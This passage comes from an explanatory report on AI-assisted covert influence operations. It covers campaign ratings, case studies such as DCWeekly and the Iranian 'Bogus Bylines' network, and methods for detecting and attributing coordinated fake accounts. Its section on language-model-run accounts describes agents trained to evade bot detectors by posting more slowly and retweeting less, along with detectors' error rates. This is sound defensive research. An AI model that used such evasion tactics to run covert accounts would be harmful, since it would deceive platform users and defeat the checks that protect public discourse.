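| Election platform, Malaysia | Anthropic, 2026 | 2 | About a thousand fake accounts, with no sign of real communities |
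| Radio station in Bangui | Anthropic, 2026 | 4 | Daily material on an FM station |
| International Burke Institute, Russia | OpenAI, August 2026 | Low 3 | Few views per post, but Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers |
| "Bogus Bylines", Iran, and "Dark Clark", Russia | OpenAI, October 2026 | 4 and 5 between them | Articles in real outlets; a research centre with real staff |

The last two ratings were the first that OpenAI considered high-impact, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026).

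An investigator can usually assign a category from public evidence, which makes the scale practical. But the category is based on where material has spread and is a weak guide to how many people read it. The false report that police arrested Clara Venn would be category four if a weekly paper with 900 readers printed it, but category one if it stayed in one Telegram community of 50,000 people. The number of platforms also has a large effect at the bottom of the scale, where an operator can move from category one to category two by opening accounts elsewhere that nobody follows.

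The categories are ranks, so a four isn't twice as harmful as a two, and an average of them has no clear meaning. The rise from 2024 to 2026 doesn't show that AI made operations more effective. The operations with the highest ratings placed material through a broadcaster, news outlets or an organisation with human employees, all methods that predate language models.

### A think tank with a small audience

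The Burke Institute case shows that an influence operation can be elaborate and still find few readers. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a group of ChatGPT accounts, very likely Russian, that promoted a supposed "expert community" called the International Burke Institute. Its website, registered in February 2025, gave a street address in Israel and claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts.

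OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. The site credited one of these, a Migration Policy Institute paper, to an Australian professor of food chemistry. It also published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia, with polemical reports on France, Germany and the European Union. One article called Germany's former governing parties the "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", the German nickname for that coalition, so someone had probably machine-translated the article from Russian.

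The operators used ChatGPT for a fairly minor part of this. They prompted it in Russian to write social media posts, mostly in English, and to hide any sign of their native language. They posted the results on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, and replied to real Substack users, asking them to follow the institute. One operator also wrote German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" (lame duck), which criticised Ukraine and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen channels aimed at five countries. The articles and country reports on the website didn't come from OpenAI's models.

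Typical posts got few views, and the institute's own accounts had few subscribers. The twelve Telegram channels had larger followings. If each had 10,000 to 20,000 followers, the total would be 120,000 to 240,000, but some people probably followed several channels and some followers may have been fake. OpenAI concluded that the infrastructure the operation had built mattered more than the audience it had reached.

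That warning is reasonable, but it concerns what the operators might have done later, so an assessor should record it separately from the measured effect. It is also hard to attribute the Telegram audience to AI. OpenAI tied its models to logos, summaries and some of the posts, but nobody knows how many followers the channels would have attracted without them. A handful of real people in Israel may also have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, and OpenAI couldn't determine how they were connected to the Russian operators.

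### Invented reporters in real outlets

The Iranian operation that OpenAI named "Bogus Bylines" placed its articles in publications that already had readers. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes an opinion column warning Americans about the consequences of war with Iran, which ran in a small Florida newspaper under the name Ervin B. Hoskins. Hoskins, supposedly a freelance writer, was one of seven invented authors whose names appeared on almost 100 articles around the world. Pieces under his name also appeared on Daily Kos, an American political site, and in Middle East Monitor.

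The operators wrote their instructions in Persian and hid their location. According to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), they had ChatGPT check and revise the articles and write cover letters to editors, then offered the articles to small and medium-sized online publications. Most of the invented authors had biographies placing them in the United States, and the operators gave them accounts on Facebook, Instagram and X. One of the names, Michael Harrison, had already come up in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign on its platforms. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the network published more after the war between the United States and Iran began in 2026.

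This operation produced little text compared with the Burke Institute but placed it in far more credible outlets. Readers of a column in a local newspaper assume that an editor has some idea who wrote it. But Daily Kos, one of the "real outlets", lets registered users publish their own posts, so an article there is weaker evidence of an editor's approval than one in a newspaper.

The count of almost 100 articles measures output. Nobody has published how many people read them, what the readers believed afterwards, or whether any of the articles affected American policy. Many Americans opposed the war for their own reasons, and some would have liked the Hoskins column because they already agreed with it.

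AI's contribution is easier to describe here, though still hard to measure. According to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI*, OpenAI believes that AI gave the operators scale, efficiency, fluent language and editorial skill. Some of these articles may have been published only because they were well written. Estimating how much AI helped would require knowing how many articles editors rejected, both in this campaign and in an earlier one whose operators wrote without AI.

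The other operation in the October report shows that people can supply the credibility too. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian-controlled "Social Research Center" that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. It hired local researchers who apparently did not know whom they worked for, and much of what it published was their original research. The operators used ChatGPT for other tasks, including faking leaked documents. Their main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region.

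### DCWeekly before and after AI

The strongest evidence on uplift comes from DCWeekly.org, a site that changed its methods while outsiders could still see everything it published. In December 2023, the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub revealed that the site, which looked like an American news outlet, belonged to a Russian propaganda network. Until 20 September that year, it mostly copied articles from right-leaning outlets. After that, its operators generally had an AI model rewrite articles, which let them use a wider range of sources and adjust the tone and emphasis.

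*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025, *PNAS Nexus*) compared 22,889 articles from before and after the switch. All were published before the site was exposed, so the publicity can't have affected the results. The site's output of disinformation roughly doubled, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, and its range of subjects widened. In the study's survey experiment, people found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

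This comes closer than any of the company reports to running the same campaign with and without a model. But it compares the campaign before and after the switch, so anything else that changed that autumn could have contributed. The operators may have received more money or staff. War also broke out in Gaza 17 days after the switch, which gave every site that covers foreign affairs more to write about. The change in how the articles were written is much harder to explain without AI than the change in their number.

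The study measures output well and persuasion per article reasonably well, but it leaves reach open. If each article persuades its readers as much as before, then

total effect = number of articles × readers per article × effect per reader

Doubling the number of articles doubles the total only if the number of readers per article stays the same. If the site had a fixed audience with a fixed amount of time, twice as many articles would get half as many readers each, and the total wouldn't change.

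DCWeekly came close to affecting events once, when it carried a false story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought two yachts with American aid money. During the debate over further aid, Senator Thom Tillis said that some people opposed it because they thought Ukrainians would buy yachts with the money. Congress delayed the aid for months, but its members had many other reasons, including a dispute over border policy. The yacht story, which may have been made without AI, probably mattered more than thousands of rewritten articles.

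### Counts of incidents and the quality of AI content

Governments and companies also count campaigns across the world. EEAS (2026), the annual threat report of the EU's diplomatic service, recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation and interference in 2025, involving 10,500 websites and social media channels. About one in four incidents involved the use of AI tools to produce or distribute content. The service attributed 29% to Russia and 6% to China, and left almost two thirds unattributed.

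These are counts of activity, so a video that millions watched and a batch of posts that nobody opened can each count as one incident. The service also warns that its data are a selective sample, because it doesn't monitor every region or language. A rise from one year to the next could come partly from better monitoring. In the foreword, Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, says that the use of AI in incidents grew "exponentially", which is a stronger claim than a selective sample can support.

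*Cheap Tricks*, a Graphika report (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), examined what AI had done for nine well-documented operations. It found that AI had increased their speed and scale, but the quality of their content stayed low. The operations produced broken text, stiff synthetic presenters and profile pictures that still carried an AI watermark. One Chinese network republished articles from the state broadcaster CGTN under other names but left CGTN's logo on some of the images. The report concluded that researchers had largely overstated how sophisticated AI would make these campaigns, and that few real people engaged with them.

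Engagement is an imperfect guide to reach, as two of Sadek and Fulde-Hardy's own cases show. Shadow Play, a network of at least 30 YouTube channels, published more than 4,500 pro-China video essays with AI voiceovers and received 120 million views, or about 27,000 per video. Yet they judged that it failed to win organic engagement. Either many of the views weren't real, or people watched without commenting. They also found minimal engagement with CopyCop, a Russian operation that set up more than 200 websites in 2025, while the French agency VIGINUM judged its visibility very high. Both findings can be right, because a false story may get little engagement on the site where it first appeared but spread widely once other people repeat it.

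The report covers operations that investigators had caught by November 2025. The placement of the Hoskins columns, which became known in 2026, doesn't fit the report's description of such operations as spam that anyone can recognise.

### The elections of 2024 and 2026

Many countries held national elections in 2024, and AI companies had warned of the risks. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy collected the companies' later assessments. Meta concluded that the risks "did not materialize in a significant way" on its platforms. Anthropic reported that election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of its models' use, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the US vote.

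These companies had the best data, but also a strong interest in reporting good news. Their figures also measure different things. A low share of election-related use doesn't show that harm was low, because one operator with a good plan can do damage with very few prompts. Meta's image generator refused 590,000 requests for images of US politicians, including election deepfakes, and OpenAI's refused more than 250,000 in the month before the election. Many of those requests must have come from people who were curious or joking, so the number of refusals overstates the number of deceptions prevented.

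Early verdicts on AI's role in the US midterms of November 2026 were cautious. A week before polling day, the journalist Casey Newton headlined a column "The AI election that wasn't", but qualified this with "for now". On election day, Newton (2026), in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms*, still asked whether the AI companies' old-fashioned monitoring rooms were working. Both pieces were written before the results were known, and a campaign may save its best falsehood for the last few days. The fake video about James Talarico, for example, appeared after early voting had begun in Texas.

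The number of people who viewed that video measures its reach, but the election result can't show how the video affected them. An assessor would need people who had stated their voting intentions before the video appeared, and would then compare those who saw it with similar people who didn't. Even that comparison could easily be wrong, because people who follow political accounts closely enough to see such a video on its first day differ from the average voter.

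### An illustrative estimate

When nobody has measured beliefs, an assessor can still work out roughly how large an effect could be:

people persuaded = people reached × effect per person × share that lasts

This example compares two invented cases, a post with 2,000 views and a national broadcast with two million viewers. If a quarter of the post's views come from separate real people who read it, it reaches 500 people. If half of the broadcast's viewers are paying attention, it reaches one million. We assume that a third of the effect lasts, in line with persuasion experiments that followed up after a month. The effect per person is the least certain number. The high estimate is 19 percentage points, the immediate rise in agreement that Goldstein and colleagues found among readers of GPT-3's propaganda. The two lower estimates are guesses that allow for distraction and competing information.

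| Effect per person | Post with 2,000 views | National broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | Fewer than 1 person | About 670 people |
| 2 points | About 3 people | About 6,700 people |
| 19 points | About 32 people | About 63,000 people |

The post persuades far fewer people than the broadcast, even assuming the largest effect for the post and the smallest for the broadcast. Reach is therefore the first thing to establish. The estimates of effect size differ by a factor of almost 100, which matters a great deal for the broadcast but hardly at all for the post, unless one of the post's readers is a minister or an editor.

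To change events, a campaign has to change what people do as well as what they believe. Suppose that 6,700 people come to believe that Venn took bribes, and one in ten of them switches to her rival as a result. Each switch changes the gap between the two candidates by two votes, so the broadcast changes it by about 1,340 votes. In an election with five million voters, that is less than 0.03% of the total, enough to change the result only if the race were extremely close. A town election with 20,000 voters would be much easier to tip, if enough of the people who switched lived there.

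To find AI's uplift, the assessor has to estimate the effect of the same campaign without AI and subtract it from the estimate with AI. If the station would otherwise have broadcast an equally persuasive script by a human writer, the uplift in belief is zero however large the audience, and AI has only saved the operator the writer's wages.

### The sceptical case

*Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), an essay by Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, makes the best-known argument that fears of AI disinformation are exaggerated. It addresses three common worries, that AI will increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality and personalise it. On quantity, it argues that there is already far more misinformation than anyone reads, and that a small group of people who actively look for it account for most of the consumption.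 On quality, it argues that crude fakes already satisfy that group, and that skilled forgers could make good ones before AI. On personalisation, it argues that a tailored message still has to reach its target, and that political messages generally have small effects.

The common thread is that demand and attention limit misinformation, so lowering the cost of producing it changes little. Simon and Altay applied this reasoning to elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), written after the 2024 elections. They argued that it is hard to persuade voters in large numbers, with or without AI, because voters have stable loyalties and hear from many competing sources.

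Much of the evidence since then supports them. Most of the operations in the ratings table had almost no audience, and DCWeekly's extra articles were no more persuasive than the old ones. Their argument about personal data has also held up fairly well in experiments. Their case is weaker for conversations with chatbots, which have proved more persuasive than short messages. It also applies less to operations that don't need a mass audience, such as one that deceives a few dozen activists or gets an editor to publish a column. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can raise both the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but regards their influence on public opinion as an open question.

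One reply to the sceptics is that investigators mainly find the poorly run operations. GZERO Media's *Generative influence* reports that Josh Goldstein of CSET warned against reading too much into OpenAI's first report, in 2024, because nobody knew which operations remained undiscovered. The EU's figures show how much this could matter. If its analysts caught half of all incidents without AI but only a quarter of those with it, the 405 incidents without AI and 135 with AI that they recorded would imply true totals of 810 and 540, and the true share with AI would be 40%. If AI instead makes operators careless and easier to catch, and the two detection rates are reversed, the share would be 14%.

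The argument from detection bias has limits, however, because a campaign that moved a whole nation's opinion would have to reach millions of people, which would be hard to do unnoticed. Undetected operations are more likely to be small and precise, or to look like the ordinary opinions of many separate people. An AI swarm would aim for the second kind, which the sceptics' evidence covers least.

Another reply is that the damage builds up slowly as people lose trust in everything they see. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick tested part of this in 2020 by showing about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The deepfake left people uncertain more often than it fooled them, and those who were uncertain had less trust in news on social media. The first finding is fairly solid because it comes from random assignment. The evidence that uncertainty reduces trust is weaker,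 because people who already distrust the news may also be quicker to doubt a video. The experiment measured trust immediately afterwards, so it can't show a decline over years. Trust in news had also been falling in many countries before deepfakes existed.

The liar's dividend, the benefit that politicians get from dismissing true reports as fake, has better experimental support. The Decoder noted in 2024 that Donald Trump had exploited it at least twice, once by falsely claiming that a photograph of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was made with AI. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of real scandals involving politicians and then read the politicians' responses. Calling a written report of the scandal misinformation won back some support and worked better than apologising or saying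 nothing, but the same claim didn't help when people saw the scandal on video.

That result is reassuring about video, but the data are from 2020 to 2022, before anyone could make a convincing clip from a text prompt. Voters who have since seen many such clips may find the excuse more believable. The experiments also tested general claims of misinformation, which politicians made long before AI, so they don't isolate what AI adds. Researchers could test this by repeating the video experiment and reminding half the participants how good synthetic video has become.

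None of this harm would appear on the Breakout Scale, which rates only campaigns. A politician can deny a genuine recording even when there has been no campaign.

### What a simulation can measure

Since researchers can't run a real campaign twice, some simulate one. IO Factory, a simulator by Schroeder and others (August 2026), creates an artificial social network with three kinds of agent. Civilians are the audience. Operators post, comment and follow people for the campaign. A manager, hidden from other users, reviews progress and sends the operators instructions. The campaign goes through ten phases, from reconnaissance to evaluation.

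The simulator follows each message step by step. A post has to appear in a civilian's feed or search results, and the encounter has to meet set criteria before it counts as an exposure. A language model then judges the post, and a fixed rule uses that judgement to decide whether the civilian's belief changes and by how much. The researchers run the simulation again without the operators and calculate what they call directional lift:

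lift = movement towards the campaign's goal with operators − movement without them

Suppose civilians' average support for Venn falls from 50 to 44 when operators attack her, and from 50 to 48 when there are no operators. The lift, meaning the extra drop when operators are present, is four points, and every point can be traced to particular posts. Nobody can make this comparison for DCWeekly or the Hoskins columns.

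But the researchers choose how much each exposure changes belief. If they assume that each exposure lowers support by half a point, eight exposures produce the four points. If they assume a tenth of a point, the same eight exposures lower support by less than one point. The sceptics and their critics disagree about this number, so a simulation that takes it as an input can't show which side is right.

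Researchers could make the rule more realistic by fitting it to field experiments such as the eight-week chatbot study. Until then, they can use the simulator to see how changing the feed alters the number of people exposed, which depends much less on assumptions about psychology. Defenders can also use it to test detection methods, because they know which simulated accounts belong to the operator and can count how many a method finds.

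## Detecting coordinated campaigns

In a real campaign, unlike in a simulation, someone has to work out which accounts are fake, and a single post is rarely enough to tell. "Venn takes bribes" reads the same whether an angry resident typed it or an operator had a model write it. Even proof that a model wrote it wouldn't show that the account is fake, because many honest people write with AI.

Researchers first tried to judge accounts one at a time. According to *TeleTwin* (2026), which simulates crisis discussions on Telegram, they began looking for coordination between accounts once operators started mixing automated accounts with ones run by people. Early methods for detecting coordination looked for the same link or text posted many times within a short period, a pattern that operators can easily avoid by using a language model.

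Investigators look for what Meta calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which several accounts or pages work together to deceive and fake accounts are central to the effort. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) distinguishes this from coordinated behaviour, which is unusually similar activity by any accounts, genuine or not. For example, union members who all post the same slogan on the morning of a strike are coordinated but not inauthentic.

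### Signs of coordination

The timing of a campaign's activity is hard to disguise because its staff keep working hours. In *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained detectors on Twitter accounts using only the time of each action and whether it was a post, reply or repost, then tested them on Reddit accounts run by the Internet Research Agency (IRA). Given one IRA account and one ordinary account, the best detector ranked the IRA account as more suspicious about 94% of the time. A detector that used the text of posts did so 98% of the time when trained on Reddit, but only 81% when trained on Twitter. The IRA changed its subjects and personas between platforms but kept Moscow office hours on both. An AI swarm wouldn't need to keep office hours, so timing may become a weaker signal.

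Accounts can also post at the same moments. To measure this on Telegram, Tian and Rizoiu counted a group's original posts in each ten-minute window and calculated

*S* = variance of the group's counts / average variance after shifting each channel by a random number of whole weeks

The shift preserves each channel's weekly habits but breaks any connection between channels, so *S* is 1 when those habits explain everything. If two channels each post in a tenth of all windows, always the same ones, *S* is 2. A group of 23 channels associated with Iranian media scored 1.48, compared with about 1.11 for similar political channels. But a cluster of cryptocurrency advertisers also scored 1.48, and ordinary newsrooms publish the same story within minutes of each other. It helps to check whether channels coincide more with their own group than with outsiders. Channels linked to Iranian news agencies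 coincided hardly more with each other than with outsiders, which suggests they were reacting to the same events as everyone else. Channels that exchanged promotions coincided with each other 1.8 times as often as with outsiders.

Shared infrastructure is usually stronger evidence. Many website owners paste in an analytics code that sends visitor counts to their account, so two sites with the same code probably have the same owner. Graphika's *Falsos Amigos* used this method to link supposed news sites including News Amigo and Newspaper Amigo. According to Domino Theory's *France identifies network of fake news sites managed by Chinese state media*, the sites' posting schedule matched that of the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN to the minute, and a French government agency later identified 13 sites that CGTN managed.

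However, a common owner needn't have a political motive. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that fewer than 300 operators run most of the AI-written news sites that the journalist Jean-Marc Manach has found, and that such sites earn substantial advertising revenue.

Account histories can show a batch of accounts opened in the same week, or an old account that suddenly changes topic. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* examined covert pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026 and found that operators were reusing old accounts for new campaigns. The accounts posted half as much as before and more slowly. More of the pro-Russian accounts also stopped posting for a long stretch each day, as a person does to sleep.

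Repeated stories and links between accounts can show how a campaign divides work among its accounts. Each year the company found about 15 pro-Russian accounts with tens of thousands of followers that wrote much of what the others reposted. In 2026, 72% of these accounts' posts were original, compared with 10% across all the covert accounts. Someone reading only one of the small accounts would see mostly reposts.

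### Who can see what

No single organisation has all of this evidence.

| | Can see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Requests, drafts, plans and payment details, often before anything is public | Who read the result; work done with other companies' models |
| Social platform | Logins, devices, deleted posts and how many people saw each post | Prompts; activity on other platforms and websites |
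| Outside researcher | Public posts on many platforms, website records, leaked documents, local context | Logins, prompts and most deleted material |

The Bangladeshi operator who mass-produced headlines switched among 29 Claude accounts. Each batch of requests had the same format. Anthropic could see this pattern, but Facebook and YouTube could not, because only the finished videos appeared on their platforms. If the operator had used a downloadable model on a private computer, no developer would have seen the requests.

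Companies and researchers therefore share leads. Anthropic began its investigation in Bangui after a tip from outside investigators. All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes two invoices for ChatGPT and Claude that connected these tools to a key figure in the Russian operation there. Meta removed 37 Facebook accounts and 29 pages in response to another Russian campaign in Africa, according to the newspaper Vanguard. ADF Magazine quotes investigators who gave OpenAI their findings about that campaign, and OpenAI ran its own investigation before removing the network from its service.

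That second investigation was important because when one company bans an account solely on another's word, the ban looks like independent confirmation but rests on the same evidence. Sharing that evidence, such as domain names and account lists, lets the recipient check it.

Outsiders can also correct a company's assessment of a campaign. OpenAI had placed one operation in category three of the Breakout Scale, largely because British websites appeared to have formed partnerships with it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) revised that rating after the French agency VIGINUM and independent researchers showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add their material without the websites' knowledge.

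### The network of 70 fake news sites

Anthropic found the French advertising agency's account while investigating influence operations in the region, and at first it had only the account's requests as evidence. Each request specified a fixed data format, an exact length and three or four links to other articles on the same site. A legitimate publisher might automate its formatting in the same way. But the account also had Claude rewrite a single story in opposite political directions for different audiences and add politics to stories that had none, which was more suspicious. The articles then appeared under the names of invented journalists.

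The next evidence came from the websites, whose operator had registered the domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025. On 11 September 2025, within three minutes of each other, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, with the tone adjusted for each region.

The three-minute burst was a good reason to look more closely, but it didn't establish coordination. If two unconnected sites each published one article on the subject at a random time that day, the chance of the articles appearing within three minutes of each other would be about 1 in 240. For three sites it would be about 1 in 77,000. But publication times aren't random. When a news agency sends out a report, dozens of its customers may post nearly the same text within minutes.

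The hosting was much stronger evidence that the sites were connected. All of them ran from a single deployment, one installation of website software that served roughly 70 domains, and its identifier led to one account. A web design firm could conceivably run one installation for many honest clients, but those clients would have employed real reporters.

Each site also had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other accounts commented on and spread the articles. Most of these accounts were created in June and July 2025, when the sites were also new, and many had AI-generated faces. Anthropic traced the whole network to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. It banned the account and the organisation, then gave other companies the deployment identifier and a list of sites and accounts.

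The ban came in December 2025 at the earliest, at least eleven weeks after the three-minute burst. Such delays are common, and *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026) notes that analyses of whole campaigns are often retrospective and hard to use in real time. This delay probably did little damage. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but real readers hardly responded to most of the articles Anthropic examined. Tolerance.ca's *Anthropic a révélé une opération d'IA* (2026), a repost from the news site Global Voices, says that journalists in the Democratic Republic of Congo had not known about the operation.

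The agency's customers are still unknown, including any with a stake in the Congo–Rwanda conflict. The sites ran 318 articles on the Democratic Republic of Congo, which mostly supported its government's position, and the great majority of the network's early fake followers had ties to the country. But those articles make up less than 4% of the total. Someone else may have paid for the rest, or the agency may have published many of them just to raise the sites' search rankings, since the articles were designed to do that.

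Anthropic found no evidence that any government directed the work. A government that benefits from an article hasn't necessarily ordered it, and a company or a wealthy supporter could also have wanted it published. The agency's contracts and bank records might identify the customers, but an AI developer doesn't have them.

### The base-rate problem

Anthropic investigated one suspicious account in depth. A platform that scans every account faces a different difficulty, because nearly all of them are genuine. Suppose that 1,000 of a platform's 1,000,000 accounts are fake, and that a detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine accounts. Then

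correct flags = 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

false alarms = 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

Although the detector seems excellent, fewer than one in eleven of the accounts it flags are fake. For half of its flags to be correct, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in a thousand genuine accounts.

Real detectors do worse than the one in this example. When Tian and Rizoiu set their timing detectors to flag 1% of ordinary Reddit accounts, the detectors caught between 9% and 47% of IRA accounts. The ordinary accounts flagged at a looser setting tended to post on weekdays, like people with office jobs. A threshold chosen on one platform also can't simply be reused on another, since one chosen on Reddit flagged 99% of ordinary Twitter accounts.

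A second detector helps if its errors are independent of the first's. With the same error rates, it would reduce the 10,940 flagged accounts to about 900 fakes and 100 genuine users. But both detectors often flag the same genuine users, because members of a real campaign group post at the same times, share the same links and follow each other. If the second detector wrongly flagged 30% of the genuine users flagged by the first, about 3,000 of them would remain, and fewer than a quarter of the flagged accounts would be fake.

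A flag should therefore start an investigation, with a person deciding whether to suspend the account. Reviewing 10,940 accounts at five minutes each would take about 900 hours. Reviewing suspected networks as groups is faster and gives the reviewer more context, but a wrong decision affects everyone in the group.

Reviewers also need help from software. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, used data from a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network. Eighty bots, trained by trial and error to spread a message without being caught, mixed with human participants, 86 of whom took an active part. The researchers scored detection with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged accounts that are bots) and recall (the share of bots caught):

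F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Combining people's reports with AI predictions worked better than using either alone. Men and women both scored about 0.45, where 1 is a perfect score. Native English speakers scored 0.52 and others 0.15, possibly because the native speakers knew more about the American policies under discussion. The sample was small, but the gap is a reason to give cases to reviewers who know the language and the local politics.

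Some errors will get past any reviewer, so users need to know why they lost an account and to have a different reviewer look at the decision. The number of successful appeals is a poor measure of a platform's mistakes. If a platform suspended all 9,990 genuine users in the example and a fifth appealed, its appeal figures would leave out nearly 8,000 wrongful suspensions.

### Accounts run by language models

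A detector trained on old campaigns may have learned the habits of particular operators. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tested this with 20 campaigns from Twitter's archives and with simulated agents. Each agent chose the emotion, type and timing of its next post, and a language model wrote the text. After each post, the detector flagged the account, cleared it or waited for more posts.

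The researchers trained agents and detectors against each other in turn. They then trained a final detector, IO-AI, on the resulting agents, from the easiest to catch to the hardest. The table gives F1 scores averaged over fake and genuine accounts. Half the accounts in each test were fake, so guessing would score about 0.5.

| Detector | Familiar campaigns | Unseen state actor | Unseen actor, later period | Agents trained in advance to evade |
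|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, which reads text | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| IOHunter, which uses text and links between accounts | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| IO-AI's design, trained only on past campaigns | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| IO-AI | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The text detector, IO-AI and IOHunter perform similarly on familiar campaigns. On an unseen actor, the text detector does hardly better than guessing, while IO-AI and IOHunter keep most of their accuracy and score almost the same as each other. IO-AI has a clear advantage when agents try to evade it.

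IO-AI missed 15% of adaptive agents overall and wrongly flagged about 10% of genuine accounts. On the platform with a million accounts, those rates would mean 850 correct flags and 99,900 false alarms. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the genuine accounts in the test matched the campaigns in topic and activity and so were harder than average to tell apart from them. Even so, IO-AI is better suited to ranking accounts already under suspicion than to scanning a whole platform.

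The simulation also suggests that operators face a trade-off between gaining engagement and avoiding detection. Agents that learned only to seek engagement mostly became easier to catch, because they took up the fast, emotional retweeting typical of the archived campaigns. Agents that learned to evade detection waited longer between posts and retweeted less. The covert accounts on X have slowed down too, although that doesn't prove their operators were trying to evade detection.

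These campaigns date from 2018 to 2021, before operators had capable language models, and the simulated agents reflect their designers' assumptions. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) outperformed 11 other detectors on two datasets of accounts driven by language models. However, one of those datasets is itself a simulation, and good results on known datasets are weak evidence that a detector will catch the next campaign. In *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026) use a fairer design, training on 13 older datasets and testing on two newer ones.

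### Attribution and its errors

Evidence that accounts work together does not establish who runs them or, as with the French agency, who paid. Investigators therefore need to state their confidence in each conclusion separately. In intelligence work, high confidence usually means that several good, independent sources agree, though the judgement can still be wrong; moderate confidence means that the conclusion is plausible but not well enough corroborated; and low confidence means that the evidence is fragmentary.

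The Iranian cases provide an example of strong evidence. The users hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly told Claude where they were and which institutions they worked for. Their documents had official footers, and public sources confirmed the roles of several people involved. An operator trying to frame someone else would find it much harder to fake all of these clues than any one of them.

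Behaviour alone doesn't reliably show who runs an account. In the timing study, a model trained on a Venezuelan operation usually gave higher scores to the IRA's accounts than to the Venezuelan ones. Two Six Technologies doesn't attribute the accounts it finds to the Russian or Chinese governments, because supporters may act without orders. Its models had an average precision of 86%, so about 14 of every 100 accounts they flagged would be wrongly flagged.

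Mistakes in detecting campaigns can harm real people. In 2018 Facebook deleted the event page for a protest against a white nationalist rally in Washington because a fake page called Resisters had created it. Genuine activist groups were co-hosting the event and lost their means of reaching people who planned to attend. The MEK-linked operation copied a real activist's writing style, so a detector that matched accounts by style could easily have flagged the activist as well. A false public accusation can do more damage than a suspension, particularly where a government wants a reason to call its critics foreign agents. Investigators can limit the harm by publishing their evidence, withholding the names of accounts they are unsure about, and correcting errors as prominently as they announced the original findings.

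### Researchers' access to platform data

Outsiders can check such claims only if they can get the data, and getting it became much harder after 2022. In 2023 Twitter ended free access to the interface that researchers used to download posts in bulk, and its plans for large-scale use cost tens of thousands of dollars a month. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers had used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open to academic and non-profit researchers but not to most newsrooms. The shortage of recent data is one reason that researchers still train new detectors on campaigns that Twitter exposed years ago.

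The EU's Digital Services Act restores part of this access. Under Article 40, very large platforms and search engines must let qualifying researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, use public data. Since October 2025, vetted researchers at research organisations can also apply through a national regulator for data that isn't public. These researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security.

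Enforcement has begun. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

The route for public data is of little use once a platform has deleted a network, because the posts are no longer public. The vetted route could in principle provide them, but an application may take months, which is too long for a campaign aimed at next week's vote. Both routes are also limited to research on systemic risks within the EU, so a researcher in Kinshasa studying the 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo would have to show how they affected Europeans.

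## Verifying content and correcting false beliefs

Whether AI made something and whether it is true are separate questions that need different evidence. Suppose an operator posts a genuine photograph of police at Clara Venn's office, taken on the day of the burglary there, with a caption saying they had come to arrest her. A tool that checks for AI would correctly identify the picture as a camera photograph, but the caption would still be false. If Venn's press officer then used a chatbot to tidy up an honest denial, the same tool could flag the denial as machine-written.

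The difference matters more as AI text becomes common. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026. They estimate that by August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 11.6% on the most widely linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked, which include those of hair salons, roofers and dog walkers, so a rule against AI text would mostly affect sites like these.

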